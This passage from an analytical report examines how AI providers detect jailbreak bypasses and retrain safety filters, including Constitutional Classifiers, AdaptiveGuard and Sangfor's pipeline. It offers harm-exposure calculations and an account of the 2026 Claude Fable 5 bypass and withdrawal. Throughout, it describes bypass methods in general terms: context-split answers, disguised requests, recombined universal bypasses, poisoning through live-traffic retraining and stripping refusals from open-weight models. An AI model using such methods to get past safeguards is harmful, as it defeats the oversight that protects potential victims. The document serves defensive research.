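Self-training works best for keeping up with gradual changes in known bypasses. The self-trained filter missed most attacks from the two automated methods absent from its data. For such attacks, the researchers suggest adding examples that analysts find through Active Monitoring. Retraining on live traffic also lets users influence the training data, which creates a risk of poisoning.

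### Retraining from rewritten rules

Both approaches so far depend on attacks or traffic the provider has already received. Anthropic's filters instead start from written rules, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. The constitution lists kinds of content the filter should block, such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals, and kinds it should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

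A language model turns the rules into training data by writing requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rephrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known bypasses. Another language model generates more attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Engineers then train the filter on all this material, adding a separate collection of harmless requests to help limit false positives.

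To respond to a new kind of harm, engineers edit the rules, generate new data and retrain the filter. For the router bypass, they could forbid code for getting into someone else's device and explicitly allow questions about testing one's own equipment. The second rule matters as much as the first, because Sharma and colleagues found that permitted categories are essential for limiting over-blocking. If the rules already cover the subject and only the technique is new, engineers would instead add the technique to the step that rewrites examples.

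This method has an advantage over proliferation from a single bypass because the rules cover a whole subject, not only the requests that attackers made. The filter's intended behaviour is also easier to inspect, since an engineer can read a rule and disagree with it, which is hard to do with thousands of training examples. But someone still has to recognise what the rules failed to cover.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method in two main ways. First, they invited people to attack a prototype that blocked information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, 183 people took part over two months, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal bypass that worked on ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use, which makes the result less impressive.

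The researchers then trained an improved version on new rules about chemical weapons and tested it on 10,000 generated bypass attempts. Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic increased by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Changing the rules produced a usable filter for the new scope, but the test didn't measure how long such a change takes.

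A public trial in February 2025 left the same question open. Over seven days, 339 people attacked a filtered model in more than 300,000 exchanges. For the first five days, nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions. By the end, four people had, one of them with a universal bypass. Anthropic said it could "rapidly" adapt the rules to new attacks, but the trial did not test this because the company kept the filters unchanged to give participants a fixed target.

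#### When new training data is not enough

Retraining can't give a filter information that it never receives. In further tests of Anthropic's first-generation filters, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks in which the answer looked harmless unless it was read together with the request. One filter checked the request and another checked the answer, so the second lacked the context it needed. Training it on more of these answers would have helped only as far as they contained other clues.

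Anthropic therefore changed the filter's input as well. It replaced the two separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the request, but still generated the training data from written rules. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat requests. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the new one, which is less than half the rate.

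At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four weaknesses, so finding only two could easily be luck. The researchers had a stronger reason for the change, because they knew which weakness they were trying to repair. The new filter cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, which led to the cheaper two-stage design.

### Filters that adapt while in service

Several recent systems try to connect detection to retraining so that people have less to do. They differ mainly in what triggers an update, which matters more than how fast the training runs.

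#### Updating after every unusual input

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for services such as the customer assistant of Transurban, an Australian toll-road operator. The researchers had found that a version of Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 12% to 50% of the same requests in three disguised forms. Their filter, based on the small language model GPT-2, measures how far each input is from its training examples. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the filter treats the input as a possible new attack and updates itself, changing only a small set of added parameters.

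To test it, the researchers converted harmful requests into ten types of bypass. For each type, they held back 50 examples for testing and fed the remaining 50 or so to the filter one at a time, updating it after each. They reset the filter before each new type. The filter reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, while Llama Guard needed four under the same procedure. Some types took many more, up to 38.

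The filter also retained most of its earlier ability. On 954 ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, its median F1 score after the updates was 85%, compared with 80% for the best version of Llama Guard. The F1 score falls when a filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones, and a perfect score is 100%. In a more realistic test, the researchers updated one filter on all ten types in sequence without resetting it. The filter caught every held-back example when they used all the training inputs, and 98% on average when they stopped training on each type after it reached 95%.

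These results are less convincing than they sound, because the update stream contained only bypasses that the detector had already flagged as unusual. The detector's published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a service with ten million requests a day would get 350,000 false triggers. A toll-road assistant receives mostly short questions on a few subjects, so an unusual input is more suspicious there than in a general chatbot. Even so, the experiment didn't test what happens when the filter learns from many unusual but harmless requests.

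The held-back examples are also all harmful, so a filter that had learned to block everything written in the new style would score 100% on them. The ordinary prompts would not reveal the mistake, because none of them uses that style. Sangfor's filter had this fault, blocking two thirds of harmless requests written in the style of one bypass technique.

#### Pairing harmful and harmless examples

Ming and colleagues designed Sangfor's system to prevent this. An update begins when the company's security staff confirm that the filter has missed a new bypass technique or a new category of harmful content. They provide a description and at least 30 examples, which they can find through customer feedback, internal testing, research papers and security forums. For new categories, software also searches live traffic for groups of at least 30 similar conversations that differ from the training data,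 and staff decide whether each group represents a real threat.

Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new bypass technique, they apply the same style to both kinds of request, so the filter can't use the style alone as a sign of harm. For a new category, every harmless example covers the same subject as the harmful ones. The harmless examples for gambling, for instance, include requests for material that discourages it. A separate step checks each label against criteria specific to the new threat.

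Next, the system submits each example to the current filter eight times. It keeps every example that the filter gets wrong at least once or answers with low confidence, because the filter can learn the most from those. It also keeps some easy examples, taking more of them from the side that the filter already handles well. These easy examples prevent the filter from correcting one error by developing the opposite one. When Ming and colleagues left them out in the gambling case, the retrained filter blocked 8.8% of harmless requests instead of 1.5%. When they reversed the proportions, it blocked 8.0%.

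Sangfor uses the filter's own judgements only to select examples, whereas Piet and colleagues used them as labels. Sangfor's labels come from the way the system generated the examples and from the separate check. The filter's uncertainty can therefore help Sangfor's system choose examples, but it can make the labels unreliable in Piet and colleagues' system.

Finally, the system trains a new filter on the selected examples and all those from earlier rounds. If the new filter fails automatic tests, the system generates more data or runs a second stage of training that penalises missed attacks more heavily than false positives. After two failures, it hands the case to staff.

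An ordinary round takes about 16 hours, of which roughly two are human work. Writing the examples takes about five hours, checking and selecting them takes three, and training takes six. A round with the second training stage takes about 24 hours. Sangfor's staff previously needed between 40 and 90 hours per threat to collect and label data, retrain the filter and correct its failures. The 16 hours start at the staff's confirmation, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed that the filter was missing the threat.

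From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The other involved a language that the models writing the training data handled poorly. On the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, the final filter's F1 scores ranged from 96% to over 99%, measured on examples from real traffic that it hadn't trained on. It also scored above 92% on three sets of attacks reproduced from academic research. Over the six updates, its scores rose slightly on five of six general safety tests and fell by a quarter of a point on the sixth.

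This is the most complete evidence in these studies that a provider can repeatedly retrain a filter in service without the filter losing its earlier abilities. But the company's own staff and academic partners carried out the evaluation, and they selected the six threats they describe. The test sets also contain a much larger share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic does, so a customer can't infer from a high F1 score how many of its own users the filter will wrongly block. The system covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't address misuse that develops over a long conversation.

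Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on the same six threats. Its detector flagged none of the requests in two categories of misinformation, so the filter never updated for them. For the other four threats, the detector flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples. The researchers then gave AdaptiveGuard all of Sangfor's training examples, including those it had not flagged, and it still scored lower than their own filter. They had a reason to favour their own system, but the failure on misinformation follows from AdaptiveGuard's design. Its detector reacts to unusual inputs, so it can't start an update when harmful requests look like ordinary text, as these did.

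Sangfor keeps human confirmation partly to make poisoning harder. This step takes only two of the process's sixteen hours.

#### Learning from published attacks

A provider can also update its defence before anybody uses a new bypass on its service. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for newly published attack datasets and research papers at a fixed interval, such as weekly or monthly. It selects datasets partly by popularity, extracts harmful inputs and answers from them, and adds these to collections that the defence consults. It stores descriptions of new techniques from the research papers in a separate collection.

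This lets a provider collect examples without monitoring its users. But it works only for published bypasses, and popularity is a rough measure of their quality. A weekly search would also have come too late for the router bypass, which forty accounts used within hours of it appearing on a forum.

### How many examples are enough?

The minimum number of examples varies widely between systems. Peng and colleagues obtained large improvements from one example per attack family, while Sangfor asks for at least 30. Research on malware suggests why a provider might wait for more. *FARM* (2026) presents a classifier that sorts malware into families and adapts to a new one from a few samples. It postpones full retraining until it has at least 100 samples of that family, because a handful may not be representative. The researchers chose 100 by experiment and regard it as adjustable.

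Proliferation doesn't remove this problem. A thousand variants of one bypass contain more variety than the original, but they all depend on a language model's interpretation of a single case. If that interpretation is wrong about what makes the bypass work, more variants will repeat the error. Peng and colleagues' results fit this concern, since most methods improved with more observed examples and fine-tuning worked less well on altered attacks than on the original ones.

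A provider can respond quickly by training a provisional filter on variants of the first confirmed example, then retrain it once it has collected enough real examples. For the router bypass, the forty uses from the first night would already exceed Sangfor's minimum, if the log analysis finds them all. A bypass that only one careful attacker uses may never produce enough examples to reach that minimum.

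## Does a faster response reduce harm?

A retrained filter can lower the attack success rate within hours, but that rate measures only how often a bypass attempt gets a forbidden answer. Harm also depends on how many people try, what they do with the answers and whether they could have found the same help elsewhere. If a fix cuts the success rate from 50% to 5% while publicity brings ten times as many attempts, the model gives as many forbidden answers as before. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also cautions that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because the information it gives may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

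Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, connect safeguards to harm with a calculation. They estimate the yearly harm from one kind of misuse as

expected harm = attempts per year × average chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The harm that the assistant adds is the difference between the harm in a world with the guarded assistant and the harm in a world without it. Safeguards reduce this added harm by slowing attackers down. Suppose an unguarded assistant would give a novice a 10% chance of success after 100 hours of work, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60 hours. The novice now needs 160 hours to reach the same 10% chance, and harm falls only if some people give up before then. A bypass that anyone can copy from a forum cuts those 60 hours to almost zero, and a fix is useful to the extent that it restores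 them.

### What each day of delay costs

A simpler calculation isolates the effect of speed. It counts the harmful uses of one bypass from the day attackers start using it:

harmful uses = daily rate × (days to detect + days to fix) + daily rate × share that gets past the fix × days remaining.

Suppose attackers succeed with a new bypass 20 times a day over 90 days. Detection takes either 2 or 30 days, and the fix takes either five days or six hours. The fix then stops 93.6% of later uses. The scenario's numbers are invented except for the 93.6%, which is the reduction Peng and colleagues measured on altered attacks after using one example from each attack family.

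| Days to detect | Time to fix | Uses before the fix | Uses after the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | – | 1,800 | – | 1,800 |
| 2 | 5 days | 140 | 106 | 246 |
| 2 | 6 hours | 45 | 112 | 157 |
| 30 | 5 days | 700 | 70 | 770 |
| 30 | 6 hours | 605 | 76 | 681 |

The faster fix cuts the total by more than a third when detection is quick, but by only about an eighth when detection is slow. It prevents 89 harmful uses in both cases, because each day saved in detection or retraining prevents about 19 (20 × 0.936). A provider that takes a month to notice a bypass would therefore gain far more from faster detection than from a faster fix. Cutting detection time from 30 days to 2 would prevent 524 harmful uses with either fix.

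When detection takes two days and the fix takes six hours, most of the remaining uses come after the fix. If the fix stops 93.6% of later uses, making it instantaneous would prevent only about five more, while raising the share it stops to 99% would prevent about 95. A five-day fix that stopped 99% would result in about 157 uses in total, the same as the six-hour fix at 93.6%. Finishing in six hours instead of five days would increase total uses if the rush lowered the share stopped from 93.6% to below about 88.5%.

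The provider could also reach the same total by lowering the threshold during retraining. In the router example, lowering it from 80 to 60 stopped 80 of the 90 variants that had been getting through. If the provider did this as soon as it detected the bypass and then spent five days on retraining, the total would again be about 157. But the lower threshold also blocks harmless questions from people like the technician.

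A warning from a friendly researcher can prevent more harm than any of these measures. If the provider fixes a bypass before attackers start using it, the only remaining uses are those that get past the fix, about 115 over the 90 days.

These results depend on several simplifying assumptions, mainly that attackers don't adapt. They also assume that every use is equally harmful and that the daily rate stays at 20, although a bypass posted on a public forum would probably spread. The 93.6% figure may not hold outside the benchmark. If each attempt independently had a 6.4% chance of getting past the fix, someone who tried ten times would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. Account restrictions matter because they make repeated attempts harder.

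Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response can work against real misuse only if the provider identifies new bypasses quickly, updates its safeguards quickly and uses a method that generalises to what attackers do next. Each failure also has to be low-stakes enough that the provider has time to act before serious harm builds up.

### When one answer is enough

A fix can't take back an answer that an attacker already has. Peng and colleagues accept that "relying solely on rapid response may be inadequate" where a single harmful output can directly cause substantial harm. They expect rapid response to work better where an attacker needs sustained help, with each request building on the last.

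Suppose three projects start on the day a bypass appears. The bypass is detected two days later, and retraining to fix it takes either six hours or five days. The project that needs an hour of help finishes before either fix. The one that needs four days is interrupted by the six-hour fix but finishes before the five-day fix. The one that needs a month is interrupted by either fix. Faster retraining therefore changes the outcome only for the four-day project.

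Clymer and colleagues study harms like the third. Their hypothetical developer retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly found bypasses. If the developer predicts from testing that risk will exceed a set limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, the researchers simulated many novices working on attacks, then made every safeguard fail at once, as if a universal bypass had become public. In their example, risk took three months to cross the limit because the novices still needed time to turn the assistant's help into a working attack.

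Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They count only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks, and they assume that the bypass doesn't prompt more people to try. The example therefore supports the claim that a response measured in weeks can be fast enough if the project is slow. The researchers expect updates to come too late for harms that develop much faster, and they leave that problem open.

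An attacker who expects a fix could also ask every question on the first day and save the answers. In the example safety case, experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answered requests a day. This is plausible for laboratory work, where the next question often depends on how the last step went, but less plausible for someone who already knows what to ask.

In cybersecurity, it is harder to assume that harmful projects are slow, because AI agents can carry out many steps on their own. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but noted that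 real company networks are larger and more complex. Even so, an attacker with such an agent might need only one successful bypass and a few hours, so the attack could end before the provider began analyzing its logs.

In such cases, a provider has to stop the attack while it is running or keep the capability away from most users. OpenAI does some of both with GPT-6 Astra, which it believes can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company planned to limit initial access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers. A rapid response can still protect later victims, since the bypass would otherwise remain open for the next attack.

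### When attackers change the technique

Attackers have reasons to replace a bypass that stops working. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review, describes a pattern since late 2022 in which companies close one loophole and another opens. It also reports that some people keep new bypasses secret so that companies won't close them.

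To include this in the exposure calculation, suppose that after every fix, attackers need a certain number of days to find a replacement that works as well as the original. The provider then needs two days to detect the replacement and either five days or six hours to fix it. The table gives harmful uses per 90 days, averaged over many such rounds, with the same 20 uses a day and the same 93.6%.

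| Time to find a replacement | Five-day fix | Six-hour fix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 434 | 233 | 201 |
| 7 days | 958 | 525 | 433 |
| 1 day | 1,589 | 1,282 | 307 |
| 6 hours | 1,742 | 1,631 | 111 |

Both responses are less effective when attackers adapt, but the faster fix prevents more uses in absolute terms because the provider incurs the delay again in every round. With a week between bypasses, it prevents 433 uses, compared with 89 without adaptation. But if attackers can find a replacement within hours, the service is exposed almost all the time and a faster fix helps little. The time attackers need to find a new bypass therefore matters at least as much as the time the provider needs to fix it.

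The best public evidence on how long it takes to find a bypass comes from expert testers. The UK AI Security Institute had experts look for a universal bypass for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. They needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, but more than seven hours to bypass the second, which required developing a new technique. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

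The institute links progress on some systems to several changes, including safety training, real-time monitoring and more effort to find and fix universal bypasses quickly. The comparison covers two systems in one of the best-defended subjects, and it can't separate the effect of fast fixes from that of the other changes. In other tests, the institute found recent systems that could be defeated by simple, widely available bypasses, and it found universal bypasses for every system it had tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the time for biological misuse on one model at about five hours and attributes the improvement in safeguards to targeted investment by companies, not to more capable models.

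More recent results in cybersecurity are less encouraging. According to a summary of the GPT-5.6 system card by Penligent, a security vendor, the institute found universal cybersecurity bypasses in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. The bypasses worked on long agent tasks and did not appear to reduce the model's performance. OpenAI mitigated the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. For a team that skilled, the bottom row of the table may be the realistic one.

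Most attackers are less skilled than that team, which was looking for weaknesses full time. Someone who relies on bypasses from forums has to wait for somebody else to publish a replacement. A provider can also keep old bypasses closed while it works on closing new ones. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retested the bypasses from its earlier testing periods to make sure its safeguards still covered them, and it assigned new findings to a round-the-clock rapid-response programme.

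Keeping a bypass secret also limits how often attackers use it. In the original calculation, a group that keeps a bypass to itself and uses it once a day for 90 days accounts for 90 harmful uses, fewer than the 157 that remain after a fast response to a public bypass. But a skilled group may do more damage with each use. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to help most when most people who discover bypasses are well-intentioned and use techniques similar to those of attackers. This condition is not met when only a hostile group knows the technique.

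### When attackers go elsewhere

Someone who can no longer misuse one service can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compares how much such a person would have to spend. The researchers split known bypasses into components, wrote software to recombine them, and tested several hundred thousand inputs on four models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity.

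FAR.AI found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000. It bypassed Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and developing one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. These figures are the cost of searching with FAR.AI's software, not market prices. They are consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's success against GPT-5.6, because FAR.AI recombined known techniques and held some back, while the institute's experts could invent new ones.

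FAR.AI concludes that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on its weakest capable models, since an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. It does not measure how often people switch, which could considerably change the benefit of a response. In the first example, detecting the bypass in two days and fixing it in six hours prevents 1,643 harmful uses of the provider's own service. If the people behind three quarters of those uses found equally good help elsewhere, the response would prevent only about 411 harmful uses overall.

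Rapid response has no equivalent for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer can't patch the copies that people already have. The UK AI Security Institute reports that users can remove a model's trained refusals cheaply and switch off any separate filters. In the New York Times article, Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, says that removing these safeguards was very complicated a year earlier and is now possible from a phone.

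If a blocked user switches to another model, the response can still reduce harm unless that model is good enough for the task. The institute put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months in 2025. During that time, strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", in which software makers can repair flaws and governments can prepare. Fast responses help maintain the buffer, but its value depends on what people do with the time. A provider has much less reason to take drastic measures against a bypass that obtains only what an older open model already provides.

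The exposure calculation leaves all of this out because it counts only uses of one service. Clymer and colleagues' comparison with a world without the assistant could include it if the provider also counted the help available from other companies' models. The provider would need to estimate how much less useful those models are for each kind of attack, which is harder than counting its own harmful answers.

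### Evidence from real incidents

Providers have documented parts of the response outside benchmarks. OpenAI describes repeated rounds of testing in 2025 in which the UK AI Security Institute attacked prototype systems, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tried again. The teams met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to technical fixes and others to enforcement of OpenAI's policies. This is good evidence that outside testers can find weaknesses and help a provider act on them, but most of the work concerned unreleased systems, so it shows little about how much misuse the fixes prevented.

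Monitoring can also reveal real attacks that other safeguards failed to stop. The Spokesman-Review reports that Anthropic discovered through its monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. To estimate how much harm the discovery prevented, Anthropic would have to know what the hackers would have done next and whether they continued with another model.

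A provider that knows about a bypass may also choose not to close it at once. The same article describes a simple bypass that the security company LayerX reported to Anthropic in spring 2026. It could make Claude attack a computer network, and it was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped both attackers and companies testing their own defences. Faster retraining can't shorten a delay caused by disagreement about which uses to allow.

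None of this evidence compares harm before and after an automatic response. OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards gives refusal rates in the company's own tests, but no count of harmful uses before and after any fix. The UK AI Security Institute measured the effort of expert testers, FAR.AI measured the cost of a search, and Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment. The claim that a faster response reduces harm is therefore inferred from benchmarks, simulations and the plausible idea that attackers do less damage when they have less time.

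A provider could test whether a faster response reduces harm by publishing the number of confirmed harmful uses per day before detection, after the first emergency measures and after it deployed the retrained filter. A drop could mean that attackers had stopped or that they had moved to a new bypass that the monitoring missed. To check, the provider would have to keep searching its stored conversations for months, using methods that don't depend on the retrained filter, and add any harmful uses it found to the earlier counts.

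## What happened after the reported bypass of Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from all users for nearly three weeks because of one reported bypass. The company then retrained a filter, accepting that it would raise more false alarms, and spent the rest of the summer reducing them.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic opened Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to selected organisations for defensive work.

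Anthropic doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before the launch. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, describes the safeguards as conservative and reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Contrast Security's summary of the launch tests says that an outside bounty programme found no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

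Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several security flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Herrera and Nolan reconstruct the aftermath in *The week that changed AI* (2026), using interviews with people on several sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of every company's most advanced models worried him. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson said that governments do ask the company about security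 risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Accounts of the next day conflict. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Officials say they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal. If so, they must have started almost as soon as Amazon contacted them. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

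At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat access by a foreign national as an export even inside the country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

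### A dispute about severity

Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to its Mythos models.

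Anthropic had an obvious stake in that result, but outside specialists also doubted that the finding was dangerous. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. They named several other models that could review code in a similar way and argued that the order took a useful tool from defenders. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She called the government's response out of proportion to the report and warned that any fix would only weaken the model for defence.

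Anthropic's explanation relies on its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its filters block on purpose. Requests beyond the margin are either ambiguous, meaning they could serve attack or defence, or clearly harmful, such as a request for a chain of exploits. Anthropic calls a bypass minor if it gets responses to requests in the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, but not to clearly harmful ones. By 30 June, it had classified every reported bypass of Fable 5 as minor.

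A filter with a wide safety margin makes such reports more likely because it blocks some routine work, and anyone who gets around it to do that work has technically bypassed a safeguard. The number of reported bypasses is therefore a poor measure of danger without an examination of what each one allowed people to do. Anthropic's classification of this bypass as minor is also debatable, because demonstration code for a flaw is a kind of exploit, and Anthropic's rules still forbid Fable 5's successor from developing exploits. The case for that classification depends mostly on the finding that weaker models could write the same code.

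Officials considered the model itself as well as the bypass. One told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Even someone who accepted all of Anthropic's tests could worry that the next bypass would go further. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

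The government may also have had reasons it didn't publish. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Confirmed use by attackers would have made the finding much more serious. But Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

The bypass was probably not the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it extended access to an earlier Mythos model beyond the organisations they had approved. The company was also in a separate court dispute with the Pentagon, though Sacks denied any connection.

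The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical tests behind the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether other available models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade the department to restore access. An outsider would need these facts to judge whether the response was proportionate.

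### The retrained filter

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

Claude Fable 5 came back with a filter retrained to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts or results for altered versions of the technique. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, updated filters did worse on altered attacks than on the original ones, so the 99% figure may overstate the protection against attackers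 who vary the technique.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and it doesn't confirm the 99% figure. The praise covers both sets of safeguards, so it isn't evidence that retraining improved them. It also seems inconsistent with the order, which the same department imposed.

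The new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the filter but did not say how large the increase was. Without that number, nobody outside the company can judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false flags.

Another reason to doubt that the fix prevented much harm is that blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just named among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If that model's own safeguards let a request through, the user may get much the same help. The retrained filter would matter more if the technique could also unlock something that only Fable 5 can do, but Anthropic maintains that it didn't.

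### The loosening in August and September

Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 at launch. It feared that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company replaced the launch filter. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the filter's constitution to set out in detail which harmless uses were exempt, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter.

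In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 should now usually answer questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says the filter now distinguishes harmless from dual-use requests more accurately, but the company also moved the boundary so that fewer harmless requests fall within the safety margin. The 85% reduction reflects both changes and is measured against an unusually broad block.

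On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives, and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The two measures differ because interventions include correct blocks. Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to a rule change that lets users have Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them.

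Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old safeguards intervened 100 times and 25 of those interventions blocked searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Permitting such searches removes all 25 without making the filter any better at recognising harm. If the total falls to 40, at most 35 of the 60 avoided interventions can come from a more accurate filter. Anthropic has not given the real split.

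One test suggests that Fable 5.1 distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better than Fable 5 did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes how a language model picked out purely defensive sessions, such as writing secure code and repairing known flaws, from a sample of real cybersecurity traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 had, though more than Opus 5. If the language model sorted the sessions correctly, permission to search for new vulnerabilities can't easily explain why Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive work.

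The system card and the announcement may use different baselines. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", while the announcement compares the number of interventions with Fable 5's "previous safeguards", which could mean the stricter ones in force since July. If so, part of the 60% reduction would only reverse the increase caused by the July filter.

The newly permitted use is also close to the one that started the dispute. Amazon's researchers had used a bypass to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Two months after Fable 5 returned, its successor would identify them on request if the user supplied source code. Of what Amazon reported, only the demonstration code is clearly still forbidden.

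Anthropic had a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards. Joseph Perla, founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had said in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

#### Did the looser filters miss more harmful requests?

Fewer false alarms are a clear gain only if the filter still catches harmful requests. For biology, Anthropic says the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but Anthropic doesn't give a miss rate for either filter.

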